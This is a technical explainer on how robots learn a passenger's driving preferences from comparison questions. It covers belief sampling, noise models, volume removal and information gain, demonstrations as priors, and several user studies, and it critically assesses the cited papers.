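Suppose the robot has seen one pick of trajectory 1, with β = 1, and the walk moves only among the three passengers from the example. A proposed step from the speed-minded to the balanced passenger raises the score from 0.27 to 0.67, so the walk always accepts it. The walk accepts the reverse step 40% of the time, because 0.27 / 0.67 is about 0.40. If it proposes each of the other two passengers equally often, in the long run it spends 48%, 15% and 37% of its time at the three passengers, which are the beliefs in the table.

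The walk uses only ratios of scores, so the program never has to compute the difficult sum. Weights outside the ball have a score of zero, so the walk never goes there. Sadigh uses an adaptive version of the walk, as do Bıyık and Sadigh. This version adjusts the size and direction of the proposed steps to fit the samples it has already drawn.

Samples represent likely weights better than unlikely ones. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples. If the robot assigns the true weights a probability of 0.00004, as in the example after a slip at β = 5, they will appear 0.04 times on average in those samples, so they will usually be missing. The robot then chooses its questions without considering them until they appear in a later set. This can happen because Sadigh's program draws new samples from the full record of answers before each question.

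A random walk can also get stuck on one peak of the belief and never find another if a deep valley separates them. The logistic formula prevents this because it is log-concave in the weights. A function is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, which means it can't have two separate peaks. If the passenger picks trajectory 1, the logarithm of the chance of that answer is −log(1 + exp(−β w · ψ)), which never curves upwards. Multiplying the chances of several answers adds their logarithms, and the sum never curves upwards either. The uniform prior is also log-concave because the ball it covers is convex. So the belief has no second peak, however many answers the passenger gives and however badly they contradict each other.

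This makes sampling efficient, and Sadigh cites algorithms that run in polynomial time. But it also means that the belief can never favor two different sets of weights while ruling out everything between them. If two people share a car and give opposite answers to the same question, the robot's belief will be highest for weights that make the two trajectories equally good, even if each person has a strong opinion.

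### A shortcut that ignores how strongly the weights agree

The random walk works best if it starts near the top of the hill, and finding the top means solving an optimisation problem after every answer. To avoid this, Sadigh replaces the logistic formula with a simpler one:

min(1, exp(±w · ψ))

The sign is plus if the passenger picks trajectory 1 and minus if they pick trajectory 2. Weights consistent with the answer keep their full score, and the others lose more of it the more strongly they conflict with the answer.

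The logarithm of this formula is flat on one side and a straight slope on the other, so it is still log-concave. It also has its highest value, 1, when all the weights are zero, whatever the answer. The walk can therefore always start at the centre of the ball. At β = 1, the shortcut changes the example like this:

| | Gap-minded | Speed-minded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks trajectory 1, logistic | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
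| Picks trajectory 1, shortcut | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Picks trajectory 2, logistic | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Picks trajectory 2, shortcut | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

With the shortcut, the gap-minded and balanced passengers are tied after the first answer, because both agree with it and the shortcut ignores how strongly. The differences from the logistic formula are small after one answer but grow with repetition. If the passenger gave the same answer ten times, the formula would favour the gap-minded passenger over the balanced one by 16 to 1, while the shortcut would still leave them tied.

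The shortcut isn't a true probability, either, because the chances of the two possible answers add up to 1 + exp(−|w · ψ|) instead of 1. For an indifferent passenger, the sum is 2. As a result, the robot overestimates the likelihood of weights that score the two options about equally, by a factor of up to two per answer.

The most extreme case is a passenger with all weights at zero, who has no preferences and answers at random. Under the logistic formula, the chance that this passenger gives any particular series of ten answers is 1 in 1,024. Under the shortcut, every series gets a probability of 1. The robot can still learn that a passenger is unreliable, because inconsistent answers push its belief towards shorter weights, but it can't learn that a passenger is reliable, because consistent answers no longer push its belief towards longer ones.

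For most purposes, the faster sampling probably justifies this error. The robot mainly needs the direction of the weights, and with four features, the overrated weights near the centre of the ball take up little of its volume. The error also shrinks as β grows, provided the designer includes β in the exponent. At β = 5, the shortcut changes the beliefs in the example by less than 0.01. But anyone who wants to use the length of the weights to measure the passenger's reliability should keep the logistic formula. Bıyık and Sadigh leave the shortcut's error out of the mathematical guarantee for their method.

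### Starting from the passenger's own driving

A robot that starts with the uniform prior uses its first few questions to rule out the possibility that the passenger likes collisions. A better starting belief would make those questions unnecessary. In a study with real people, Sadigh started with the same reference distribution for everyone and updated it with each person's ten answers. Most participants ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and simulator, but starting from a shared belief and asking only ten questions could also make the weights similar.

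A more personal starting belief can come from a demonstration. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, propose a method called DemPref, which has two stages:

1. The passenger drives one or more trajectories. The robot starts with the uniform prior and multiplies the probability of each set of weights by exp(βᴰ × w · Φ), where Φ is the total of the features over all the demonstrations.
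2. The robot asks comparison questions and updates this belief after each answer in the usual way, with a separate coefficient for answers.

Palan and colleagues set βᴰ at 0.1 for demonstrations and β at 5 for answers, because they expect people to be much better at judging trajectories than at producing them. The two numbers are hard to compare, since the passenger chooses a demonstration from a vast number of options. The effect of βᴰ also depends on the units of the features. With feature totals as small as those in the slow-car table, a demonstration would make the most favoured weights only 1.3 times as probable as the least favoured. If the totals were 50 times larger, that ratio would be over a million.

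The first stage also leaves out the denominator of the noisy-rationality formula, the sum over all the trajectories the passenger could have driven, even though this sum depends on the weights. Suppose the passenger demonstrates following the slow car, a trajectory with a closeness of 0.4. Because 0.4 is positive, the robot becomes more inclined to believe that the passenger *likes* being close to other cars. But the alternative was overtaking, with a closeness of 0.6, so the full formula would shift the belief toward the passenger disliking closeness.

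The omission does little harm if βᴰ is small and the designer measures each feature relative to its average over the possible trajectories, since following would then have a negative closeness. Comparison questions don't need this adjustment, because any constant added to a feature cancels when the robot subtracts one trajectory's features from the other's.

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with a simulated user in the top-down driving simulator. They measured success with the alignment score, which is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over the robot's belief. It starts at 0 for the uniform prior and reaches 1 when all the probability lies in the right direction. They ran each condition eight times:

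- With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 questions to reach a score that took 30 questions without a demonstration.
- With three demonstrations, it did better than with one, but only during roughly the first ten questions.

A saving of 20 questions is large, though the exact figure is a little uncertain. The experiment as described stops at 25 questions, so the figure of 30 must come from longer runs or extrapolation. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, report the same driving results but give a default βᴰ of 0.02 instead of 0.1.

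More demonstrations aren't always better. When Palan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated robot arm, three demonstrations worked worse than one, though still better than none. It is harder for people to give good demonstrations with the arm, and several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

Another version of the method kept the demonstration on the screen as an extra option in every question, to limit the damage from poor demonstrations. Whenever the user preferred another trajectory, that trajectory replaced the demonstration. A test used the best and the worst of 100 generated driving demonstrations. With the worst, the robot needed 10 questions to reach a score that otherwise took well over 25. With the best, it needed 10 questions instead of about 20. Some of this gain may come from the extra trajectory itself, because users ranked all the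 options and a ranking of three contains more information than a choice between two.

The bigger problem is that the program produced the demonstrations by planning the best trajectory it could find for the true weights, so even the worst of them was an attempt at what the simulated user wanted. Real drivers may not demonstrate the style they want as passengers, since some participants in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a style other than their own. Such a passenger's demonstrations would accurately show how they drive but not how they want to be driven, and further demonstrations would only strengthen the robot's mistaken belief. This is a good reason to keep βᴰ low, so that a modest number of answers can override the starting belief.

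Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, who trained a physical robot arm. Participants preferred the robot that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions to one that learned from five demonstrations alone (p = .02). This result is evidence for asking questions, but we can learn little from it about the value of the starting belief, because no robot in the study learned from questions alone.

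Bıyık and colleagues recommend that a robot learning from both demonstrations and answers collect the demonstrations first. For a fixed set of demonstrations and answers, Bayes' rule gives the same belief in any order. But the robot chooses its questions based on what it already believes, so a demonstration can improve only the questions asked after it.

The paper presents a theorem that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information about the weights as starting with questions. The argument is sound for a single question, because a robot that picks the most informative question given the demonstration can't do worse than one that picks without it. The argument is weaker for a series of questions, because picking the best next question each time doesn't always produce the best series. In an unlucky case, the robot could in principle learn more by asking questions first.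 In practice, starting with demonstrations is still the sensible order.

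## How does the assumed noise decide which question the robot asks next?

Passengers will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot tries to choose informative ones. For every pair of trajectories it could show, it uses its belief and the choice model to predict the passenger's answer, then scores the pair by how much it expects to learn. The scoring rules differ mainly in how they account for the passenger's mistakes.

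### Removing as much volume as possible

Sadigh uses a rule called volume removal to choose questions. If the robot updates the probabilities of the weights after an answer but leaves out the division in Bayes' rule, they add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the volume that the answer removed.

In the example with three possible passengers and β = 1, the chances of picking trajectory 1 were 0.88, 0.27 and 0.67, which average 0.61. If the passenger picks trajectory 1, a volume of 0.61 remains and the answer removes 0.39. If they pick trajectory 2, the answer removes 0.61. The robot can't know which answer it will get, so it scores the question by the smaller removal and looks for the question with the highest score:

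maximise min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

E is the average over the robot's belief. The score can't exceed 0.5, which a question reaches when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. Sadigh notes that maximising the *expected* removal leads to the same question.

The program builds a question from scratch by choosing a starting state, the other car's moves and two sequences of control inputs for the passenger's car. With samples in place of the full belief, the score changes smoothly as these values change. The program can therefore calculate which small change in steering or acceleration would raise the score, make that change, and repeat until no small change helps.

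Sadigh tested this with a simulated user in the driving simulator, against two alternatives. One drew two sets of weights from the belief and showed the best trajectory for each. The other picked the highest-scoring question from a sampled list. Building questions from scratch brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than either alternative did (p < .0001 for both). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests' 1,999 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated successive steps of the same runs as independent observations. In another test, the methods could choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produce them. Building from scratch then had no advantage over the list, presumably because a list can cover a few feature differences much better than it can cover all possible manoeuvres.

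The robot chooses greedily, picking the best next question without planning further ahead. Sadigh proves that if the greedy robot asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes, on average, at least 1 − ε times as much volume. With ε = 0.05, for instance, 30 greedy questions remove on average at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy would remove with 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, which here means that a question removes less volume if the robot asks it later.

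The theorem assumes that the passenger's answers follow the logistic formula, that the robot updates its belief with the same formula, and that sampling and searching introduce no errors. Sadigh acknowledges that the search may miss the best question, and that even the best available question may remove very little volume.

### The same animation twice

A bigger problem is that the robot can remove volume without learning anything. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a robot can get the highest possible score by showing the passenger identical trajectories.

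The proof is short. For a question with K options, write p(q) for the average chance of answer q over the robot's belief. Answer q comes with probability p(q) and removes a volume of 1 − p(q), so the expected removal is

Σ p(q) × (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²

The chances p(q) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then 1/K. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K on average. If all K trajectories are identical, a noisily rational passenger picks each with probability 1/K whatever their weights are, so the question reaches this limit. (The printed proof averages the squares instead of squaring the averages, but this slip doesn't affect the conclusion.)

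The robot learns nothing from the passenger's answer to such a question. Every set of weights loses half its volume, so the robot's belief is unchanged once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the robot asked twenty questions that each compared a trajectory with itself, it would remove all but about a millionth of the volume. No strategy could remove more, so the robot would satisfy Sadigh's guarantee even though its belief had not changed.

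Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice because the search is imperfect. It usually stops at a question that no small change can improve, and this question may be more informative than the identical pair.

The failure also depends on the logistic formula, which makes a pair of identical trajectories the best question. The sampling shortcut min(1, exp(±w · ψ)) gives both answers a score of 1 when the trajectories are identical. If the robot also uses the shortcut to compute the volume, an identical pair removes no volume and becomes the worst question.

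Nearly identical pairs are a more common problem than exact copies. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that is learning how fast a person wants it to move and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal splits this range in the middle, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect chooser's answer would rule out half the speeds, but a real person can barely see the difference between the two.

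### Subtracting the passenger's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, as in the maximum-entropy derivation, but use base-2 logarithms, so the unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

The definition is awkward to compute because it involves the entropy of the whole belief before and after each possible answer. Bayes' rule gives a simpler form. Since

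P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer)

the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights equals the average of log₂ P(answer | w) − log₂ P(answer). The average of −log₂ P(answer) is the entropy of the answer as the robot predicts it, and the average of −log₂ P(answer | w) is the entropy that remains if the weights are known. So

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − passenger's own uncertainty about the answer

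The second term is an average over the passengers the robot considers possible. A question is good when the robot can't predict the answer but the passenger would hardly hesitate. This calculation uses the same probabilities as volume removal, so it takes a similar amount of computation.

Two questions show the difference. Every possible passenger answers the first at random. The second divides the passengers into two equally likely groups, one that always picks A and one that always picks B.

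| | Everyone answers at random | Clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A in the first group | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of A in the second group | 50% | 0% |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Passenger's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If passengers never made mistakes, they would always be certain of their answers. Information gain would then favour the question whose answer the robot could least predict, and for a choice between two trajectories, volume removal would pick the same question, so the two rules disagree only because of the noise. A robot that uses volume removal allows for mistakes when it interprets an answer but in effect ignores them when it chooses a question.

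When the robot chooses questions by information gain, the best question depends on β. Suppose there are four possible passengers, all equally likely. A subtle question splits them two against two, but the options differ in reward by only 0.5 for each passenger. A blunt question splits them one against three, with a reward difference of 3 for each passenger.

| | Subtle question | Blunt question |
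|---|---|---|
| Volume-removal score, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Volume-removal score, β = 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Information gain, β = 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Information gain, β = 10 | 0.94 bits | 0.81 bits |

Volume removal favours the subtle question whether passengers are noisy or reliable. Information gain favours the blunt question when passengers are noisy, because they would answer the subtle one almost at random. When they are reliable, it favours the subtle question, which splits the possible preferences more evenly.

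### Letting the passenger answer "about equal"

A passenger who can't decide between two trajectories has to guess, and the robot reads the guess as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal". Their formula has a threshold δ, which stands for the smallest difference in reward that the passenger can notice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

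P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If δ is 0, the third answer has no chance and the formula becomes the ordinary one with β = 1. Bıyık and colleagues set δ at 1 in their main experiments, which gives these probabilities:

| Reward of A minus reward of B | A | About equal | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
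| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

An "about equal" answer is informative because it lowers the probability of weights that give the two trajectories very different scores. Bıyık and colleagues checked this in a separate simulation by discarding all the "about equal" answers. The robot then learned more slowly in the driving task and in two of the three other tasks.

The option also means that an identical pair no longer has the best volume-removal score, though it comes close. With δ = 1, an identical pair removes 0.64 of the volume on average, and the maximum for three answers is 0.67. With δ at about 0.69, all three answers to an identical pair would be equally likely, so the pair would again have the best possible score. Information gain avoids this problem because an identical pair has zero gain for any δ.

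### Are the questions any easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, including the top-down driving simulator. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and gave the robot a fixed list of 500,000 questions, made from random control inputs. The simulated users made mistakes according to the choice model. In the driving task, these were the average numbers per user:

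| | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, no "about equal" option | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers with the option | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| "About equal" answers | 11.0 | 9.0 |

A wrong answer here means choosing the trajectory with the lower reward. Choosing questions by information gain led to fewer wrong answers, mostly in the early questions, and gave higher alignment scores than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the third option. The ranking was the same in the three tasks where the researchers also built questions by continuous optimisation instead of picking them from the list.

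A third rule chooses questions at random, and users made only slightly more mistakes with it than with information gain. Most of the difference in the table between information gain and volume removal therefore arises because volume removal chooses unusually hard questions. Information gain chooses questions that are about as easy as random ones but much more useful.

In the study with real people, 15 participants answered questions about driving and about a simulated robot that tosses an object into a basket, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. They could not answer "about equal". After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

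Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < .005). In the driving task, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart (p < .05). At the end of the two simulated tasks, they compared trajectories, one optimised for the weights learned with each rule, and on average preferred the one from information gain (p < .05).

This is better evidence than the simulation, because the answers came from people rather than from a program that followed the choice model. But the study didn't compare the chosen questions with random ones, and the final result for driving rests on one judgement from each of 15 people. The researchers had also asked participants to rank the features in plain language beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. This may have made the participants behave more like the model than ordinary passengers would.

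### When should the robot stop asking?

Each question takes some of the passenger's time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each one a penalty, measured in bits, and subtract it from the information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest net value and stops when even that value is negative.

There is a proof that the best time for the robot to stop is when no single question would bring enough information to justify asking it. Later questions partly repeat earlier ones, so a series of questions can't bring more information than the sum of what each would bring if the robot asked it now. If no single question is justified now, a longer series can't be justified either.

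The argument works for a series that the robot fixes in advance, but not for one where each question depends on the previous answers. Suppose there are four equally likely passengers, two who care mostly about speed and two who care mostly about distance, and each question costs 0.9 bits. The robot has three questions to choose from:

- The first separates the speed pair from the distance pair, but passengers slip 2% of the time. It is worth 0.86 bits.
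- The second singles out one of the speed passengers from the other three, without slips. It is worth 0.81 bits.
- The third does the same for one of the distance passengers, and is also worth 0.81 bits.

None of these questions is worth 0.9 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But if it asks the first question, it can use the answer to choose between the other two, and the one it chooses is then worth almost exactly 1 bit. Together the two questions bring 1.86 bits, more than the 1.8 needed to justify asking both. The stopping rule is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, but it can stop too early. Bıyık and colleagues' guarantee for greedy information gain relies on the same property of diminishing returns, so it too covers only series of questions fixed in advance.

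The rule also needs a cost, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of a passenger's time is worth. The researchers set the cost using 100 simulated users, so that the robot stopped roughly when the alignment score levelled off. When they tested this cost on 100 other simulated users, the robot stopped close to the best moment. A designer can't tune the cost this way for real passengers, because computing an alignment score requires knowing their true weights.

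### Ten questions at a time

The robot also has to find its next question quickly enough to keep the passenger's interest. Bıyık and Sadigh report that in the driving task, the robot took an average of 79.2 seconds to produce each question when it used continuous optimisation and drew new samples after every answer. At that rate, producing 150 questions would take more than three hours, not counting the time to answer them.

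The program chooses questions in batches of ten and updates the belief only after each whole batch. It starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, whose features it computes once. It ranks the pairs by the entropy of the answer and keeps the top 200. The ten highest-ranked questions would make a poor batch because they tend to be near copies of each other. The best method for avoiding this is successive elimination, which repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with lower entropy until ten remain.

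This takes 5.5 seconds per question, or about 14 minutes for 150. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison may be biased, because the batch method chooses from a ready-made list and the slow method doesn't. They argue that the slow method would still be slow with a list, since it has to draw new samples after each answer.

The first nine answers in a batch of ten can't influence the tenth question. In a simple test system with noisy simulated users, batches needed more questions than the one-at-a-time method to reach the same alignment, but fewer than random questions. In two other tasks the one-at-a-time method did poorly, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to its search getting stuck. Their guarantee for batches is weak because it counts only one question per batch as removing any volume. For batches of ten, it therefore allows ten times as many questions as Sadigh's guarantee.

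Batches also let the robot question many people in parallel. But the ranking by entropy leaves out the passenger's own uncertainty, as volume removal does, so it is also biased toward hard questions.

### Finding better trajectories to compare

A rule can only choose among the trajectories the robot thinks of, and random control inputs rarely produce sensible driving. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, generate candidates from the belief instead:

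1. Draw many sets of weights from the belief and keep a few that point in very different directions.
2. For each of them, work out how the robot would behave if those weights were the true ones.
3. Compute the information gain for every pair of the resulting trajectories, and show the best pair.

The researchers call this counterfactual reasoning. The alternative that Sadigh's method had outperformed also drew weights from the belief and showed the best trajectory for each, but counterfactual reasoning adds a search for the most informative pair.

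The other half of the method, environment design, changes the surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel. The program tries several environments, fits a statistical model that predicts the information gain of untried ones, and uses those predictions to choose the next one. Tung and colleagues write that earlier research had not used environment design to improve questions. This claim is a little unfair to Sadigh, whose program already chose the starting state and the other car's moves.

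In tests on route choice with 10 simulated users, in a grid of different terrains and on a street network, the method converged within 15 questions, compared with about 25 for information gain over random trajectories. In new grid environments, the learned weights led to routes with 0.7% less reward than the best ones, compared with 4.4% less for the random-trajectory method. Neither half of the method achieved this alone. With counterfactual reasoning but a fixed environment, the loss was 4.5%. So the candidates seem to help only when passengers with different preferences would choose differently in the given surroundings. Likewise, on an empty road, a cautious passenger and a hurried one may want almost the same thing.

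Most other recent rules also build on information gain. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions took 958 answers to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Information gain took 563, and a rule that uses information gain as part of its score took 413. Noisier answers raised all these numbers but increased the advantage over random questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes information gain practical for rewards represented by neural networks.

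The choice of question also depends on the aim. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which concerns language models, sometimes compares candidates that already seem good and sometimes picks the comparison whose result is most uncertain. This approach might suit a passenger who only wants one good way of driving and doesn't care whether the robot knows all their weights, but comparisons between good candidates are often hard to answer.

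### The same formula decides what is easy

Information gain depends on the robot's estimate of how easily a passenger could answer. This estimate comes from the same choice model the robot uses to interpret the answer. If the model is wrong, the robot asks the wrong questions and misreads the answers.

These errors combine when, for example, the robot assumes β = 10 but the passenger's true β is 1. The robot asks the subtle question because it expects a nearly certain answer, but the passenger is right only 62% of the time. After the answer, the robot is 99% sure which pair the passenger belongs to, and it is wrong in 38% of cases.

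Underestimating β does much less harm than overestimating it. A robot that assumes β = 1 for a passenger whose true β is 10 asks the blunt question, which the passenger almost never gets wrong. If the passenger is the one the question singles out, the robot ends up 87% sure of this when it could have been certain. It will need more questions than necessary, but it still learns the right preferences. Designers who have to guess β should therefore guess low.

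Bıyık and colleagues left β at 1 instead of measuring it, and they scaled the features to have equal spread when the car drives with random control inputs. The predicted noise therefore depends on random steering and acceleration, which have little to do with human judgement.

The robot is also unlikely to discover such a mistake by itself. It could measure how often a passenger gives the wrong answer by asking questions whose answers it already knows, but it won't ask them, because a question has almost no information gain when all the likely weights favour the same answer. Repeating a question would also reveal noise, since a noisy passenger will sometimes change their answer, but the robot repeats one only if it still expects to learn something about the weights.

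In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues partly address this circularity by treating the threshold δ as unknown and choosing questions that are informative about both δ and the weights. With simulated users whose true thresholds ranged from 0 to 2, the robot learned more slowly than if it had known δ, but still faster than without the "about equal" option. But these users still followed the assumed formula, so apart from the weights, the robot lacked only δ. The researchers say the accuracy of their model of people limits the approach.

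Even with the right β, the formula has a narrow idea of difficulty, because it considers only the difference in total reward. Suppose one trajectory is faster, the other keeps a larger distance and stays closer to the lane centre, and the passenger's weights make the first much better overall. The formula counts this as an easy question, but the passenger still has to weigh three things against each other. Bıyık and colleagues suggest a cost that rewards questions in which one feature differs much more than the others:

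cost = constant − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

They used it to test the stopping rule in simulation. Tests with simulated users can't show whether it makes questions easier for people, because simulated users compute the total reward perfectly before noise is added.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to change how the person answers. Their robot arm first learns from demonstrations and identifies the features the person didn't demonstrate clearly. It then asks comparison questions about those features and explains that the person should concentrate on them. The choice model has a separate β for each feature, and the robot sets this β to zero for every feature the person is supposed to ignore. In simulation, a starting belief that was uncertain only about the unclear features beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the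 robot asked few questions. In a study with people, both this starting belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards.

Telling people what to look at probably makes the assumed noise more accurate, at least for those who follow the instruction. But a passenger told to compare only speed may still notice that one car nearly hits a truck, and let that affect their answer. With β at zero for distance, the robot would attribute the answer to speed.

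## What have robots learned from real people's answers about driving?

In several small studies, robots have learned how to drive from real people's answers. The participants watched cars on a screen. In the studies that asked for their opinion, they generally preferred the resulting driving to the alternatives. There is much weaker evidence that the robots learned how one person's preferences differ from another's.

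### Two hundred answers from a program, ten from a person

Sadigh and colleagues tested volume removal on a simulated user and then on people. The simulated user, which Sadigh calls an ideal user, was a program that compared the two trajectories using the true weights. After 200 questions, the robot's belief was close to the true weights for all five features.

People don't have the patience to answer as many questions as a program can, so each participant answered only ten. The robot used these answers to update its shared reference belief, then planned the best trajectory for the average weights in that belief. The participants rated the driving on a seven-point scale.

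For comparison, participants also rated two other trajectories. The program planned one for weights slightly different from the learned ones and the other for very different weights. Rating the learned trajectory above the very different one is only a sanity check, but rating it above the slightly different one suggests that the robot has found a local optimum, where small changes to the weights make the driving worse in the participant's opinion.

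Participants preferred the driving based on the learned weights. But Sadigh acknowledges that this doesn't show people can use the method to personalise a car, because most participants ended up with very similar weights. If one set of weights suits nearly everyone, people will prefer it to a distorted version of it whether or not their ten answers had any effect. It would have been more informative to compare the learned weights with the reference belief before any answers, or with weights learned from somebody else.

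### When ten people mostly agree

Bıyık and Sadigh gave people more opportunity to differ. Ten people each answered 150 questions about driving, in batches of ten. The later journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), adds that the participants were 18 to 53 years old and had never used the simulator. The researchers told them to aim for safe and efficient driving.

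After about 70 answers, the learned weights produced sensible driving, with the car staying on the road and steering around another car. The researchers judged this by watching the car in a scenario where the speed was constant and the robot chose only the steering. The achievement is modest, since a designer could have guessed that passengers want a car to do both.

Even after 150 answers, eight of the ten participants had very similar weights. The other two differed in how they felt about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

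Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that these two participants may have a more aggressive driving style, but that seems generous. Collisions in a top-down animation have no real consequences, and the second participant seems to have misjudged what was happening on the screen. The choice model doesn't allow for misperception, so the robot would treat it as a greater tolerance for closeness. The robot was also less certain about these two participants' weights, which would be expected if a weighted sum of the four features didn't fit their answers well.

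The questions may explain some of the agreement among the other eight. The robot chose them from randomly generated pairs of trajectories, so people probably often had to pick the less bad of two bad manoeuvres. People can easily agree about that and still disagree about how much room to leave when overtaking.

The same ten people also answered 150 questions about a simulated robot that tosses an object towards two baskets, and on this task their weights differed a lot. The researchers had told them they could choose either basket as the target. Three preferred the nearer basket and the other seven preferred the farther one. Some of the seven even preferred a long throw that missed over one that landed in the nearer basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the right basket.

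So the method can detect differences between people when the task brings them out. The similar driving weights are more likely to come from the driving task's instructions, features and questions than from a fault in the learning.

Ten people are also too few to show what share of passengers are unusual. Even if the participants were a random sample, two out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 3% to 56%.

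### Asking for the reason as well

A passenger who prefers overtaking may want to go faster or may like the other lane better. The answer to a comparison question doesn't distinguish these reasons, so *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds a follow-up question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. With seven features, a comparison and its follow-up have 14 possible combined answers instead of two, so they can provide up to 3.8 bits of information instead of one.

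The robot needs a choice model for the follow-up question too. The researchers assume that the passenger considers how much each feature contributes to the difference in reward, and usually names the feature that contributes most. The formula is exponential again:

P(passenger names feature i | w) = exp(βᶠ × |wᵢψᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(βᶠ × |wⱼψⱼ|)

Here ψᵢ is the difference in feature i between the two trajectories, and βᶠ is a separate rationality coefficient for follow-up questions. Basu prints the formula with the weight outside the absolute value, which would make a feature with a negative weight, such as closeness, *less* likely to be the answer the more it mattered to the passenger. In the accompanying text, Basu refers to the absolute value of the weighted difference, so the weight probably belongs inside.

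For the slow-car question, with βᶠ at 2.5, the formula gives these chances:

| | Lane keeping | Speed | Heading | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the trajectories | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Contribution for the cautious passenger | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Chance that the cautious passenger names it | 32% | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Contribution for the hurried passenger | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
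| Chance that the hurried passenger names it | 19% | 47% | 16% | 18% |

If the passenger says "speed", the odds that the passenger is hurried rather than cautious rise by a factor of about 2.2. The robot multiplies this factor by the one from the comparison, because the model treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known. A passenger can therefore answer the comparison wrongly and still name the right feature.

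The two trajectories differ more in lane keeping than in closeness, so the formula predicts that the cautious passenger will name lane keeping most often, even though this passenger's largest weight is on closeness. A real passenger might answer "closeness" because they generally care most about staying away from other cars. The robot would then overestimate how much closeness mattered in this choice.

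The researchers first tested the method with simulated users who made no errors, and the robot treated their answers as error-free. The tests used 20 sets of true weights and a pool of 7,000 questions. Each trajectory in the pool was the best for some plausible set of weights, so the users compared deliberate ways of driving instead of random steering.

The follow-up question improved all four measures of success. The robot gave more probability to the true weights (p < .0001) and to weights close to them (p < .0001), and its best guess was closer in direction to the true weights (p = .02). Regret, the reward that the passenger loses because the car drives by the learned weights instead of the true ones, also fell (p < .01). These p-values are probably too small, as Sadigh's were, because the tests had 778 degrees of freedom but only 20 sets of true weights.

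To make the next simulated users more realistic, the researchers estimated β from a pilot study with a few real people. The average was 1.6 for comparison questions alone and 5.65 when each comparison came with a follow-up question, so people seemed to compare much more reliably in the second case. One possible reason is that when the robot planned a follow-up, it chose trajectories that differed in only a few features. Most pilot participants also felt that naming a feature helped them compare.

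The simulations then used a β of 2 for comparisons alone and 5 for comparisons with a follow-up. The follow-up method again did better on all four measures, but it now had two advantages, the extra answers and the more reliable comparisons. The slow-car question shows how they combine. Suppose the robot considers the two passengers equally likely, and the passenger answers "overtake":

- At β = 2, the robot becomes 65% sure that this is the hurried passenger.
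- If the passenger then names speed, this rises to 80%.
- If β is also 5 instead of 2, it rises to 91%.

In this example, roughly half of the improvement comes from assuming that people make better comparisons when they also give a reason. That may be true, but the evidence for it comes from a small pilot.

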